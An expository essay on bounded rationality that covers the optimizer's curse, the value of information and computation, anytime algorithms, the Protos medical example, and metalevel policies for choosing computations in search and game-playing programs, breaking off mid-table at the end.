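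Suppose an agent estimates the values of three options, each actually worth 0, and the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is about 0.85 on average, so an agent that chooses that option expects 0.85 and gets 0. This disappointment grows as the agent evaluates more options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that it is about 2 with thirty options.

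The effect is smaller when the options differ more in true value, because the best option then depends less on a lucky estimate to be chosen. Smith and Winkler (2007) report in a correction that when the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best option 73 percent of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average (the original paper gave 0.22). When the values are three standard deviations apart, the agent picks the best option 98 percent of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.07.

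*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post about decision trees, stresses that the agent may still be making the best choice it can. Its error is to overestimate how much it will gain, which can make an earlier decision worse. Suppose the agent can take a sure 0.5 or go on to choose among the three worthless options. If it values the later choice at its highest estimate, that value will average 0.85, and the agent will often turn down the 0.5 for an option worth nothing.

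The remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent knew beforehand. Suppose the true values of options like these vary around an average m with standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation s. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the expected true value of an option with estimate y is

m + b(y − m), where b = τ²/(τ² + s²).

This shrinks the estimate toward the average, and more so when the estimate is noisier. If m is 0 and both standard deviations are 1, then b is 1/2. The highest of three estimates is now about 1.2 on average, the agent shrinks it to 0.6, and the chosen option is in fact worth 0.6 on average. The curse disappears because each shrunken value is already what the agent expects the option to be worth given the estimates, and choosing an option from those estimates adds no new information about that option's value.

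Shrinking the estimates can change which option comes first only if some are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins with estimates printed on them. One box is marked 50, and that number is exact. On each of the other nine, the printed number is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The highest of these nine numbers is 60, but all nine boxes contain 45 coins, so someone who takes the box marked 60 gets five fewer coins than they would from the box marked 50. A person who expected boxes to hold about 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5, would shrink 60 to about 49 and take the box marked 50.

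Good values for m and τ can be hard to find. The person with the boxes would have chosen wrongly if they had expected an average of 50 coins, and a bounded agent may have little experience of options like the ones it faces. If it has estimates for many similar options, it can use their average and spread. *SAGE* (2026) does this for an automated search that tries to improve prompts for language models. In each round, the search keeps the candidate with the largest measured improvement. Chaining these improvements together gives a total gain of 29.4 percent, which *SAGE* treats as too optimistic. The measurement errors are larger than the real differences between candidates, so b is below 1/2 and the correction removes more than half of each winner's apparent lead over the average.

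The right correction also depends on the agent's aim. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best method for estimating the winner's value accurately differs from the best method for minimizing regret.

An agent without a reliable m and τ can instead evaluate the winner again and use only the new estimate. This works if the new errors are independent of the ones that made the option win, which they aren't if both estimates depend on the same mistaken assumption. Analysts often face this problem when they use data to design a policy and then use a model fitted to data to predict its benefit. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) warn in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that such predictions are too optimistic, and their case study is matching refugees to places.

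## The value of a computation

An agent that chooses its own computations has to judge beforehand whether a result is likely to justify the effort, whereas an agent that learns theorems in whatever order they arrive never has to compare one computation with another. Decision theorists first worked out how to make this judgment for observations, then extended the method to reasoning. They define the value of a computation as the improvement the agent expects it to make to a decision, minus the utility lost to the time and effort it takes.

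### From information to computation

In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard showed how to put a price on information, using the example of a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company's cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $2 million. The company's best bid is $1.25 million, which wins 37.5 percent of the time and earns $750,000 on average when it wins, for an expected profit of $281,250.

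Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one of the unknown numbers. If the company knew its own cost, it could adjust its bid and expect to earn $10,417 more. If it knew the lowest rival bid, it could bid just below that amount or stay out, and expect to earn $281,250 more. Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although the bid's range is only twice as wide, because the company would know how low it must bid to win.

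These prices are also upper limits. No study could reveal more than the clairvoyant, so the company should not pay more than $10,417 for any study of its own costs. Knowing both numbers is worth $302,083, about $10,400 more than the sum of their separate values, because a company that knows only the rival bid will sometimes win a contract that loses money. Knowing its own cost as well prevents this.

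In 1968 James Matheson used the same company to calculate what analysis is worth. Building a prototype would show the company its exact cost, but would take $20,000, nearly twice what the knowledge is worth. A detailed $3,000 analysis would show only whether the cost was more likely to be low or high. Matheson calculated that this analysis would raise the expected profit by $3,472, so it is worth buying.

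I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of dynamic probability, applied similar reasoning to chess programs in the same year. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman credit him with bringing decision theory to the control of reasoning in machines (*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, 1989). In 1952 Good had already distinguished two standards of rationality. Type I rationality means following the axioms of decision theory however much time and effort inference takes, while Type II rationality takes that time and effort into account. Savage's bettor can rationally name a digit of π without computing it when the computation would take too much effort, but only by the Type II standard.

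In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a general account that treats computations as acts. A computation doesn't change the outside world, apart from using time and other resources, so any benefit has to come through the act the agent chooses afterwards. For example, when a chess program has a favorite move, examining a move further could help by lowering the program's estimate of the favorite until another move looks better, or by raising its estimate of another move above the favorite.

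### The formula

For a computation c, the value is

VOC(c) = Σᵣ P(r) × maxₐ EU(a given r) − maxₐ EU(a) − cost(c).

Here r is a possible result of the computation, P(r) is the agent's present credence that it will get that result, and a is an act the agent could choose. EU(a) is the act's expected utility by the agent's present credences, and EU(a given r) is its expected utility by the credences the agent would have after seeing r. "Maxₐ" means the highest value for any available act, and Σᵣ means the sum over all the results. The last term is the cost of the computation, in the same units as utility.

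The first term is therefore what the agent expects to get if it computes and then chooses, and the second is what it expects if it chooses now. Icard's scientist, who has to predict whether there will be ice on the roads, expects −2.5 from predicting immediately. Using a simulation first raises this to 3.75 before deducting 2.5 for running it, so the value of the simulation is 3.75 − (−2.5) − 2.5 = 3.75.

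A computation that can't change the agent's choice has no value for that choice, however much it changes the agent's credences. Suppose act A looks best now and would still look best after every possible result. The first term is then the average of A's expected utility over the results. If the agent's credences satisfy Icard's condition, that average equals A's current expected utility, so the first two terms cancel and only the cost remains.

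The same reasoning shows that a computation can't have a negative value if it uses no time or other resources. Whatever the result, the agent could still take the act that looks best now, so choosing the best act after each result must do at least as well on average. In 1967, Good published a proof of this for observations. The gain is greater than zero only if the agent gives some credence to a result that would make it prefer a different act. The ideal agent in the earlier example could therefore only lose by calculating which way to turn.

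Horvitz and colleagues use the name "expected value of computation" and start from a more general formula. They assign one utility to the combination of the outcome and the resources used. The resources get a separate term only if the agent's utility is the value of the outcome minus a penalty for the resources.

### A number that may be prime

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) gives an example that fits easily into the formula. An agent can take either $100 or a gamble that pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't.

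Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 500-digit numbers, this is about 1 in 1,151. If the number is random, the gamble is worth about $199.83, and an agent that has to choose at once should take it.

Suppose the agent could run a perfect test. In 1,150 cases out of 1,151, the test would show that the number isn't prime, and the agent would take the gamble anyway. In the remaining case, the agent would take the $100 instead of getting nothing. The test is therefore worth $100/1,151, or about 9 cents, before subtracting the cost of running it. Someone who values their time at $20 an hour should spend no more than about sixteen seconds on it. The test might well be worth running with a suitable computer program, but certainly not by hand.

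If the chance that the number is prime were one half, both options would be worth $100. With a perfect test, the agent would collect $200 half the time and $100 the other half, for an average of $150, so the test would be worth $50. In general, if the chance is p, the test is worth $100 times the smaller of p and 1 − p. That is the probability that the agent's present choice is wrong, multiplied by the $100 that a wrong choice loses.

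The difficulty of the test affects this calculation only through the cost. The calculation also depends on the agent's credence p, which depends on how the number was selected. The agent therefore has to consider why it was given this number, just as the prisoner has to consider why the jailer gave a particular answer. Someone who offers this gamble with their own money has a reason to pick a prime, and an agent that suspects this should put p well above 1/1,151.

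Partial results can change the value of further computation. Suppose the agent divides the number by each of the 25 primes below 100 and none divides it evenly. About one random number in eight passes this check, and a prime always does, so the chance that the number is prime rises to about 1 in 139. The agent should still take the gamble, but a perfect test is now worth about 72 cents instead of 9. The agent would take the gamble whatever the divisions showed, so they have value only as part of a longer plan.

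### Fredkin's paradox

The physicist Edward Fredkin pointed out that the more equal two options seem, the harder it is to choose between them, even though the choice matters less. An agent that deliberates until one option seems clearly better might therefore spend most of its time on its least important decisions.

Suppose an agent compares two options by evaluating them repeatedly, and each evaluation contains a random error. Averaging n evaluations reduces the typical error by a factor of √n, so if the gap between the options is half as large, the agent needs four times as many evaluations to detect it. Finding the better option also gains the agent only half as much, so the gain per evaluation falls to an eighth.

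Under the formula, an agent doesn't always need to know which option is best before choosing. If a shopper is certain that two brands of coffee differ in value by $1, but has no idea which is better, then finding out is worth 50 cents, because the shopper already has an even chance of picking the better one. If finding out takes ten minutes, and the shopper values that time at more than 50 cents, the shopper should just pick either brand.

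But options that look equal aren't always nearly equal. When the chance of a prime was one half, Lipman's two options had the same expected value, but the agent knew that one was $100 better than the other. This was when the test was worth most. Similarly, a family might estimate that two houses are equally good for them but think that one could easily turn out to be worth $50,000 more. If the difference is that large and each house is equally likely to be the better one, finding out which is better is worth $25,000, so they should spend a good deal of time on inspections.

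The value of further thinking depends on how the estimated gap between the options compares with the uncertainty about that gap. It is high only when either option could still turn out to be much better than the other. If one house looks $80,000 better and the family is sure this figure is off by no more than $50,000, further inspection can't change their choice. If the houses look equal and the family is sure that any difference is tiny, further inspection could change their choice but would gain them almost nothing.

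An agent often learns how much two options differ in value by starting to compare them. If a long and careful comparison hasn't shown which is better, that is some evidence that the difference is small, and so a reason to stop. One objection is that deciding how long to compare also takes effort.

### When to stop

An anytime algorithm can give an answer whenever someone interrupts it, and its answers tend to improve the longer it runs. One example is a route planner that quickly finds a route and then looks for shorter ones. An algorithm's performance profile plots the expected quality of its answer against running time. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in work on planning in the late 1980s.

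With a performance profile, the agent can work out how long to run the program. Let Q(t) be the expected utility of the act it would choose after computing for t seconds, and let C(t) be the cost of those t seconds. The agent wants to make Q(t) − C(t) as large as possible. Running for a further short time Δt adds about Q′(t) × Δt to the first term and C′(t) × Δt to the second, where Q′ and C′ are the rates at which they are rising. It should continue while Q′(t) is greater than C′(t), and stop when

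Q′(t) = C′(t).

Suppose an agent's hasty choice would lose $100 compared with the ideal one, and running a program halves the remaining loss every 36 seconds. Time costs 10 cents a second. At first the program gains about $1.93 a second, far more than the time costs. This gain also halves every 36 seconds, and after about 154 seconds it has fallen to 10 cents a second. The agent should then stop and accept an expected loss of about $5. If the stakes were twice as high, it should run the program for only 36 seconds longer, and if they were ten times as high, for about two minutes longer.

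Matheson's company faces a version of this decision in which the steps are separate. Instead of buying the detailed analysis, it can simulate its costs. The first simulated result costs $750, including $400 to set up the simulation, and each additional result costs $350.

| Simulated result | Added expected profit | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1,150 | $750 |
| Second | $680 | $350 |
| Third | $440 | $350 |
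| Fourth | $310 | $350 |
| Fifth | $230 | $350 |

The company should buy three. This gives it about two-thirds of the benefit of the detailed analysis for about half the price. It ends up $820 better off than if it had bid immediately, compared with $472 for the detailed analysis.

The rule assumes diminishing returns. Suppose a proof takes an hour of computing that costs $20, and is worth $100 when complete but nothing before then. The agent should do the work, but if it looked only at the next minute, it would never start, because the first minute adds nothing. Horvitz and colleagues allow for this by telling the agent to stop only when no further amount of computing would be worth its cost.

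### Protos and the ventilator

Horvitz and colleagues applied these ideas to medicine in a project called Protos. In their main example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. She may have only mild respiratory distress, or be in respiratory failure. A patient in respiratory failure who doesn't get a mechanical ventilator quickly is at high risk of cardiac arrest. But a patient with severe lung disease who is put on a ventilator needlessly may take a long time to come off it, and could catch pneumonia in the meantime.

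Treating her has higher expected utility than not treating her only when the probability that she is in failure is above a threshold. For example, if needless treatment reduces utility by 1 unit and timely treatment of a patient in failure increases it by 4, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

Protos calculated such probabilities from a belief network, a diagram of medical variables with probabilities that describe how the variables depend on one another. The network for intensive care had 37 variables. The time needed for exact calculation in such networks can grow exponentially with their size, so Protos used a method that produces upper and lower bounds on each probability and gradually narrows the gap between them.

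The variables in the network influence one another along paths that form loops, which make the calculation hard. The method selects a few variables that break all the loops once their values are fixed, then solves a simpler problem for each combination of values. In one case, five variables gave 144 such problems. The method starts with the combinations that are most probable beforehand, because their answers influence the final probability most. If the remaining combinations have a total weight of 0.1, for instance, they can add between 0 and 0.1 to that probability.

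For a typical calculation, the distance between the bounds on the probability halved about every 36 seconds on a 17-megahertz computer of the time. Each simpler problem took 12 seconds in the plotted run, and at that speed all 144 would take almost half an hour. After 72 seconds, with about 4 percent of the work done, the bounds were about 0.25 apart, a quarter of their original distance.

That is often enough to make the decision. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the bounds are 0.25 and 0.5. The exact probability is still uncertain, but it must be above the threshold, so further computation has no value and the doctor should treat the patient. If the bounds were 0.1 and 0.35, the probability could fall on either side of the threshold, and more computation might be worthwhile.

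Protos was designed to alternate between computing briefly and checking whether more computing was worth the time. In the examples that Horvitz and colleagues tried, the estimate could cross the threshold long before the calculation was complete, and the program obtained much of the value of a perfect, instant calculation well before the end. They call these results preliminary. Each test updated the network on a single piece of evidence, whereas a real patient would provide many. They also don't report how the method compared with a simple rule, such as always stopping after a minute.

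### Using idle time

Horvitz and colleagues proposed that a medical program use its idle time between patients to generate plausible sets of symptoms at random and record how fast the bounds converged for each. The program could then use these records to predict how much it would gain by computing for longer on a real case.

Horvitz later developed a more general theory, called "continual computation", of using idle time to work on problems that are likely to come up. If an agent can do part of a problem's work in advance, each idle second spent on that work shortens the later delay by a second, provided the problem arises. The expected value of that idle second is the probability of the problem multiplied by the harm a second's delay would do.

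Suppose a program assigns probability 0.6 to problem A coming next and 0.3 to problem B. Problem A takes 40 seconds to solve and B takes 10, and a second of delay matters equally for both. If the program has 30 idle seconds and spends them all on A, it saves 0.6 × 30 = 18 seconds of delay on average. If it solves B first and gives the other 20 seconds to A, it saves only 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 15. It should work on the more likely problem until that is solved, and it can do this without an estimate of how long the idle time will last.

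The order changes if B is an emergency in which delay does three times as much harm. A second of work on B is then worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, compared with 0.6 for A, so the program should prepare for the emergency even though it is less likely. When a program can improve its answers gradually, the marginal rule applies again: it should work on the problem with the highest product of probability and rate of improvement, and switch when that rate falls enough for another problem to have the highest product.

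### What the agent has to know in advance

To use the formula, an agent needs the cost of a computation and a credence for each possible result, neither of which is easy to get. Lipman notes that an agent may not know how hard a computation will be, or whether its calculator can do it. The agent can handle this uncertainty if it can assign a probability to success, as Icard's scientist did by giving the exact calculation a 0.4 chance of finishing. But for an unfamiliar kind of problem, it may have no good basis for choosing a probability.

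The cost of a computation may also be inseparable from its benefit. In the ventilator example, Horvitz and colleagues assume that delay harms only a patient who is in respiratory failure, so the cost of computing depends on what the program is trying to find out. Suppose the present probability of failure is 0.25, and a minute of computing will change it to 0.1 or 0.4 with equal probability. As before, needless treatment has a utility of −1 and immediate treatment of a patient in failure has a utility of 4. Treating at once has an expected utility of 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25.

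If the program waits and the probability falls to 0.1, the doctor should not treat, which has a value of 0. If it rises to 0.4, the value of treating depends on how much of the benefit is left after a minute.

| Benefit of treating failure after a minute | Expected utility of waiting | Value of the minute's work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (no harm from delay) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.15 |

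In the last case the doctor should start the ventilator at once, even though the extra minute would give a better estimate. If delay reduces the benefit of treatment from 4 to 2, it also raises the threshold from 0.2 to 1/3, because there is less to gain from treating a patient who has already waited. The general version of the formula can handle all this, but only if the program has the rate at which the benefit declines.

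Predicting what a computation will yield is harder still. Horvitz and colleagues had measured how fast the bounds converged, but they couldn't predict from this where between the old bounds the new ones would fall. They assumed that every probability between the bounds was equally likely, both before and after further computing. These assumptions are not quite consistent. Suppose the bounds are 0 and 1, and the program expects them to be half as far apart in 36 seconds. If the shorter interval is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, it is more likely to include a value near the middle than one near either end. The program should therefore already consider the middle values more likely. Because it considers all values equally likely, its credences violate Icard's condition.

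If all values between 0 and 1 really are equally likely, halving the interval between the bounds must leave either the lower half or the upper half of that range. With a threshold of 0.5, the benefit of the next 36 seconds of computation, ignoring any harm from delay, is then twice what the program would calculate by assuming that the narrower interval could fall anywhere in the range.

The agent must also have reason to trust its later credences. Suppose the agent expects to be certain of the wrong answer tomorrow, and can bet $1 at even odds for or against its conjecture either today or tomorrow. Its credence is 0.5 today, so betting now has an expected gain of zero. Because the agent will be certain tomorrow, the reasoning is worth $1 according to the formula, but the agent would bet on the wrong answer and lose $1. The formula gives the right value only if the agent would now want to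 act on its later credences.

The optimizer's curse applies to computations too. An agent that picks the computation with the highest estimated value will tend to expect too much from it, unless it first shrinks its estimates toward what similar computations have yielded before.

The formula also compares only computations the agent has thought of. Cherniak's man with the match would have gained a lot from spending a second considering whether gasoline might ignite, but he couldn't estimate the value of considering that question without first thinking of it.

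## Choosing a sequence of computations

The formula for the value of a computation compares acting now with doing one computation and then acting. But an agent can usually follow one computation with another, and the first may be worth doing only because of what comes after it. In planning, for example, *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) points out that the value of exploring one branch of a decision tree depends on whether the agent will later explore others. So the agent needs a policy, a rule for what to do next after any results it might get.

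### The metalevel decision problem

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, defined the task of finding the best policy as a metalevel decision problem:

- A state is the list of results the agent has so far, which determines its credences.
- In each state, the agent can do one of the available computations or stop.
- A computation costs c and adds its result to the list. The agent's current credences give the probability of each result.
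- When the agent stops, it takes the option with the highest expected utility, and that expected utility is its reward.

If the agent does N computations before stopping, and μᵢ is the expected utility of option i by its credences at that point, the policy is worth

E[maxᵢ μᵢ − cN],

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The best policy makes this as large as possible.

A computation can now have two different values, which Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, calls dynamic and myopic. The dynamic value is what the computation is worth if the agent makes the best use of any later computations, and the myopic value is what it is worth if the agent stops after this one. An agent that always did the computation with the highest dynamic value, and stopped when none was above zero, would follow the best policy. But calculating dynamic values is generally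 as hard as solving the whole metalevel problem. The myopic policy uses the myopic value instead.

### One unknown option

In the simplest case that Hay and colleagues analyze, an agent chooses between a known option worth λ and an unknown option that yields 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent can simulate the unknown option as often as it likes, but each simulation reduces its utility by c. Each simulation has the same probability of success as the option itself, and the agent initially considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the agent expects the option to be worth (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure.

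Suppose λ is 1/2. If the agent runs one simulation and it succeeds, the agent takes the unknown option, now worth 2/3. If the simulation fails, the agent takes the known option, worth 1/2. The average is 7/12, so one simulation gains 1/12 before the penalty for running it.

If λ is 3/4, a single simulation can't change the agent's choice, because even after a success the unknown option is worth only 2/3. The myopic policy therefore takes the known option immediately, however small the penalty for simulating, even though a run of successes could change the choice.

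| Successes in a row | Probability | Expected worth of the unknown option | Gain over the known option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4/5 | 1/20 |

The agent could run simulations until the first failure or the third success. This plan gains 1/4 × 1/20 = 1/80 on average. The agent always runs the first simulation, runs the second with probability 1/2 and runs the third with probability 1/3, so it expects to run 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6 simulations. The plan is better than stopping at once if c is below about 0.0068.

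### How long the best policy goes on

Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. No series of computations can improve the decision by more than perfect information would, so an agent that expected to lose more utility than that by computing would do better to stop immediately. When λ is 1/2, perfect information about the unknown option's success rate is worth 1/8, so if c is 0.01, the best policy runs at most 12.5 simulations on average.

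They also prove that whenever the myopic policy continues, the best policy does too. If one more computation followed by stopping is better than stopping now, stopping now can't be best. The myopic policy therefore never stops too late, but it can stop too early, as it did in the case with λ = 3/4.

A partial converse holds. If the myopic policy would stop at some point, and would still stop whatever any further computations showed, then the best policy stops at that point too. Any plan to continue for at most a fixed number of computations has a last possible one, which by assumption isn't worth doing, so the agent would do better without it. The same then applies to the computation before it, and so on back to the first. Hay and colleagues also prove the result for plans without a fixed limit.

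This gives a firm limit in the one-option case. After n simulations, the next one is most valuable if the unknown option's expected worth is exactly λ. The simulation then succeeds with probability λ and raises the expected worth by (1 − λ)/(n + 3), so it gains at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3). Once this falls to c it stays below c, because n only grows. The best policy therefore never runs more than

λ(1 − λ)/c − 3

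simulations. For λ = 1/2 and c = 0.01, the limit is 22. A program can find the best policy by starting from the states at this limit and working backwards. The number of states grows with 1/c², so halving the cost of a simulation roughly quadruples the work of finding out how best to use it.

Other problems have no such limit. Suppose the known option is worth 1/2 and the other option's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each simulated success doubles the odds that the rate is 2/3, and each simulated failure halves them, so the odds depend only on the number of successes minus the number of failures. If each simulation reduces the agent's payoff by 0.006, the best policy is to continue until successes or failures lead by two. Two simulations that start from a tie end in another tie with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9 (Hay and colleagues mistakenly print 1/3). The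 agent then has the same beliefs it started with, so if starting was worthwhile, continuing is too. It runs 3.6 simulations on average, but no fixed number is certain to be enough.

A sensible agent can use up more utility on simulations than the decision is worth. In this example, learning the true rate would be worth 1/12, or about 0.083, and fourteen simulations reduce the agent's utility by 0.084. About one run in 290 is still tied after fourteen simulations, and in those runs the agent should continue. It can't recover the utility it has already used, so that loss doesn't affect whether the next simulation is worthwhile.

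### Why options can't be scored one at a time

Hay and colleagues use an example with three options to show that an agent can't always choose what to examine by scoring each option using only what it knows about that option, then examining the one with the highest score. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Option 3 has a known worth. The agent can find out exactly what option 1 or option 2 is worth, but each observation subtracts 0.2 from its payoff. The table gives the expected net gain over choosing immediately, if the agent continues in the best way after its first observation.

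| Worth of option 3 | Observe option 1 first | Observe option 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 0.1375 | 0.20 |

When option 3 is worth 0, the agent initially favors option 2, which has an expected worth of 1. A bad result from observing option 2 would lower that to 0.25, which still beats the alternatives, so this observation can't change the choice by itself. Observing option 1 can change it, because option 1 has a 50% chance of being worth 1.5. When option 3 is worth 1, the agent can switch to it after a bad result from option 2, so option 2 becomes the better one to observe first. Options 1 and 2 are the same in both cases, so no score based on each option alone could give the right order in both.

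Scores do work if the agent has to inspect an option before taking it. The economist Martin Weitzman proved this in 1979 for a problem about searching closed boxes, which *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Fu, Li and Liu, 2022) describes. A box's score is the number τ for which the expected value of max(prize − τ, 0) equals the cost of opening the box. The searcher opens boxes from the highest score to the lowest and stops when the best prize so far is at least as large as every remaining score. Option 1 scores 1.1, since 1/2 × (1.5 − 1.1) = 0.2, and option 2 scores 1.35, so Weitzman's searcher would always inspect option 2 first.

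The order changes because the agent may take option 2 without inspecting it. Suppose option 3 is worth 0. If inspection were required, starting with option 1 would yield 0.95 on average and starting with option 2 would yield 1.0125. If inspection is optional, an agent that starts with option 1 and gets bad news can take option 2 without inspecting it. This saves 0.2 half the time and raises the average to 1.05.

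With more boxes, the best order can depend on what the agent finds along the way. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) describes an example by the economist Laura Doval in which the searcher should open box A first, then choose whether to open B or C next based on the prize in A. Fu and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also give efficient methods for a large class of problems that have no known ones. A searcher can still get at least half of the best possible payoff by either following Weitzman's rule or taking the box with the highest expected prize unopened, whichever is better. Fu and colleagues also give an algorithm that can get arbitrarily close to the best payoff, but it takes longer as the required accuracy increases. For searchers who want to minimize costs, *Local hedging approximately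 solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection* (2024) adds some randomness to Weitzman's rule and guarantees a cost at most a third above the lowest possible.

### Simulations and slot machines

Programs that play games often use methods from the theory of bandit problems, which concerns a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payout rates. One such method, UCB1, plays the machine with the highest sum of its average payout so far and a bonus that is larger for machines tried less often. UCT applies this rule at every position in a tree of possible moves to decide which line of play to simulate next. UCT was the core of MoGo, a successful program for the board game Go.

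Hay and colleagues argue that a game-playing program choosing which moves to simulate isn't facing a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler gets a real payout from every play, so trying a poor machine loses money. A simulated game takes the same computing time whether the program wins or loses it, and only the move the program finally makes counts. Suppose one move has won 80 of 100 simulated games and another has won two of four. A gambler whose two machines had these records would expect about 0.3 fewer wins per play from the second. For the program, another simulation of the first move would hardly change its estimate, but a few more of the second might change which move it chooses. Bandit methods therefore examine poor-looking options too rarely. They also have no rule for when to stop, because they are designed for a gambler who plays forever.

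For bandit problems with independent machines and future payouts discounted at a constant rate, the statistician John Gittins proved that the gambler can play optimally by giving each machine a score based on its own record and always playing the one with the highest score. The example with three options shows that this theorem doesn't carry over to choosing computations.

Tuisov nevertheless derives UCT from the dynamic value of a simulation through a series of approximations. The first ignores later simulations. The next replaces the effect on the program's final move with the effect on which move looks best at each position the simulation passes through. The last replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of how good each move might be. The result is easy to calculate, but it ignores how far apart the program's candidate moves are in value and whether a discovery deep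 in the tree would change the program's choice among them.

### The blinkered policy

Hay and colleagues propose the blinkered policy as a compromise between the myopic policy and the optimal one. Under this policy, the agent considers any number of further computations, but only about one option at a time. For each option, it calculates how much it could gain by examining that option alone, treating the value of the best alternative as known. Each calculation involves only one unknown option, so the total work grows in proportion to the number of options, whereas the number of states in the full problem grows exponentially.

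The blinkered policy would find the plan with three successes that the myopic policy misses. But it requires that each computation be about a single option, and it misses plans that combine discoveries about two. Suppose A is equally likely to be worth 10 or 6, and B is equally likely to be worth 7 or 3. The agent favors A, which is worth 8 on average. Learning only that A is worth 6 wouldn't change its choice, because B is worth 5 on average, and neither would learning only that B is worth 7. If the agent learned both, it would switch to B and gain 1. The best plan is to examine A, and then B if A is worth 6. This gains 1/4 on average and takes an average of one and a half examinations, so it is worthwhile if each examination reduces the agent's payoff by less than 1/6, but the blinkered policy would take A without examining either option.

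Hay and colleagues compared policies on problems with 25 unknown options, each with a success rate drawn at random from 0 to 1. They ran 1,000 trials at each of a wide range of penalties per simulation and measured each policy's total loss from its final choice and its simulations. The blinkered policy, which was designed for problems like these where each simulation concerns only one option, did significantly better than all the others. Lowering the penalty soon stopped helping the myopic policy, because it quickly reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. UCB1 remained inferior even with a good stopping rule.

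They also tested the approach in Go on a small 9 × 9 board. They modified the program Pachi to use an upper limit on the value of information when choosing which of its own next moves to simulate. Deeper in the tree, it still used UCT. It stopped simulating when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. In matches of 1,000 games against the UCT version, its highest win rate was 64 percent, with 10,000 simulations per move. Its advantage was smaller with far fewer or far more simulations. The two versions used different stopping rules, so the 64 percent reflects better choices of both what to simulate and when to stop.

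Programs for Go have changed a great deal since these 2012 results. AlphaZero combined tree search with a neural network that suggests promising moves. A later version, Gumbel AlphaZero, starts from a sample of the possible moves and applies sequential halving, which simulates each sampled move equally often, drops the worse half and repeats. *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that sequential halving aims at a good final choice, whereas AlphaZero's rule aims at good results during the simulations themselves. Hay and colleagues drew the same distinction. According to *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, Gumbel AlphaZero matches the state of the art in Go and chess, and does significantly better than earlier versions when it can run only a few simulations.

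For choices deeper in the tree, *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) goes beyond the myopic rule by defining two measures of a simulation's value, one of which accounts for the effect of later simulations. Under certain assumptions, a program that always runs the simulation with the highest measured value will eventually find the best move.

### Information that doesn't matter

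An agent might instead choose the computation it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most, without considering how it will use the answer. Researchers measure this reduction in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Tuisov proves that this method can be arbitrarily bad.

Suppose an agent has to guess the answers to two yes-or-no questions. The first answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and a wrong guess costs 1 cent. The agent is 90 percent sure that the second answer is no, and a wrong guess costs $1. Working out the first answer would provide 1 bit of information and save half a cent on average, while working out the second would provide 0.47 bits and save 10 cents. An agent that can work out only one and wants the most information will pick the first, which is worth a twentieth as much as the second. That fraction approaches zero as the penalty for a wrong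 first guess does.

If the possible losses have a maximum and depend only on the facts in question, a computation that provides very little information about those facts can't have much myopic value. A computation's myopic value equals the information it provides when the agent's task is to state probabilities and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth.

### Learning which computations to do

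Calculating the best policy soon becomes impractical as a problem grows, so researchers have tried to learn good policies from practice. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, start from the fact that the benefit of a computation, before costs, lies between its myopic value and the value of perfect information. Their method estimates a computation's full value as

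w₁ × myopic value + w₂ × value of perfect information + w₃ × value of perfect information about the matters this computation bears on − w₄ × cost.

The myopic value here excludes the cost of computation. The first three weights add up to 1, and w₄ is at least 1 because the agent may go on to perform more computations, which also have a cost. A program tries different weights on practice problems and keeps those that yield the most reward.

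The unknown option with λ = 3/4 shows why such a mixture can work. The first simulation has a myopic value of 0, and learning the success rate exactly would be worth 1/32. The plan with up to three simulations gains 1/80, which is 0.4 of 1/32, and uses 11/6 simulations on average. With weights of 0.6 on the myopic value, 0.4 on the value of perfect information and 11/6 on the cost, the mixture equals the plan's net value, so the agent would start simulating whenever the plan was worthwhile.

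Callaway and colleagues compared policies on several kinds of problem. In one, the agent chose among two to five options of unknown value, like those that Hay and colleagues used. In another, it planned a route through a branching tree in which each step had a reward of +1 or −1, and it could accept a penalty to learn a step's reward in advance. The scores for both are averages over many problem sizes and penalties for computing, after subtracting those penalties.

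| Policy | Choosing an option | Planning a route (per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 0.654 | 0.392 |
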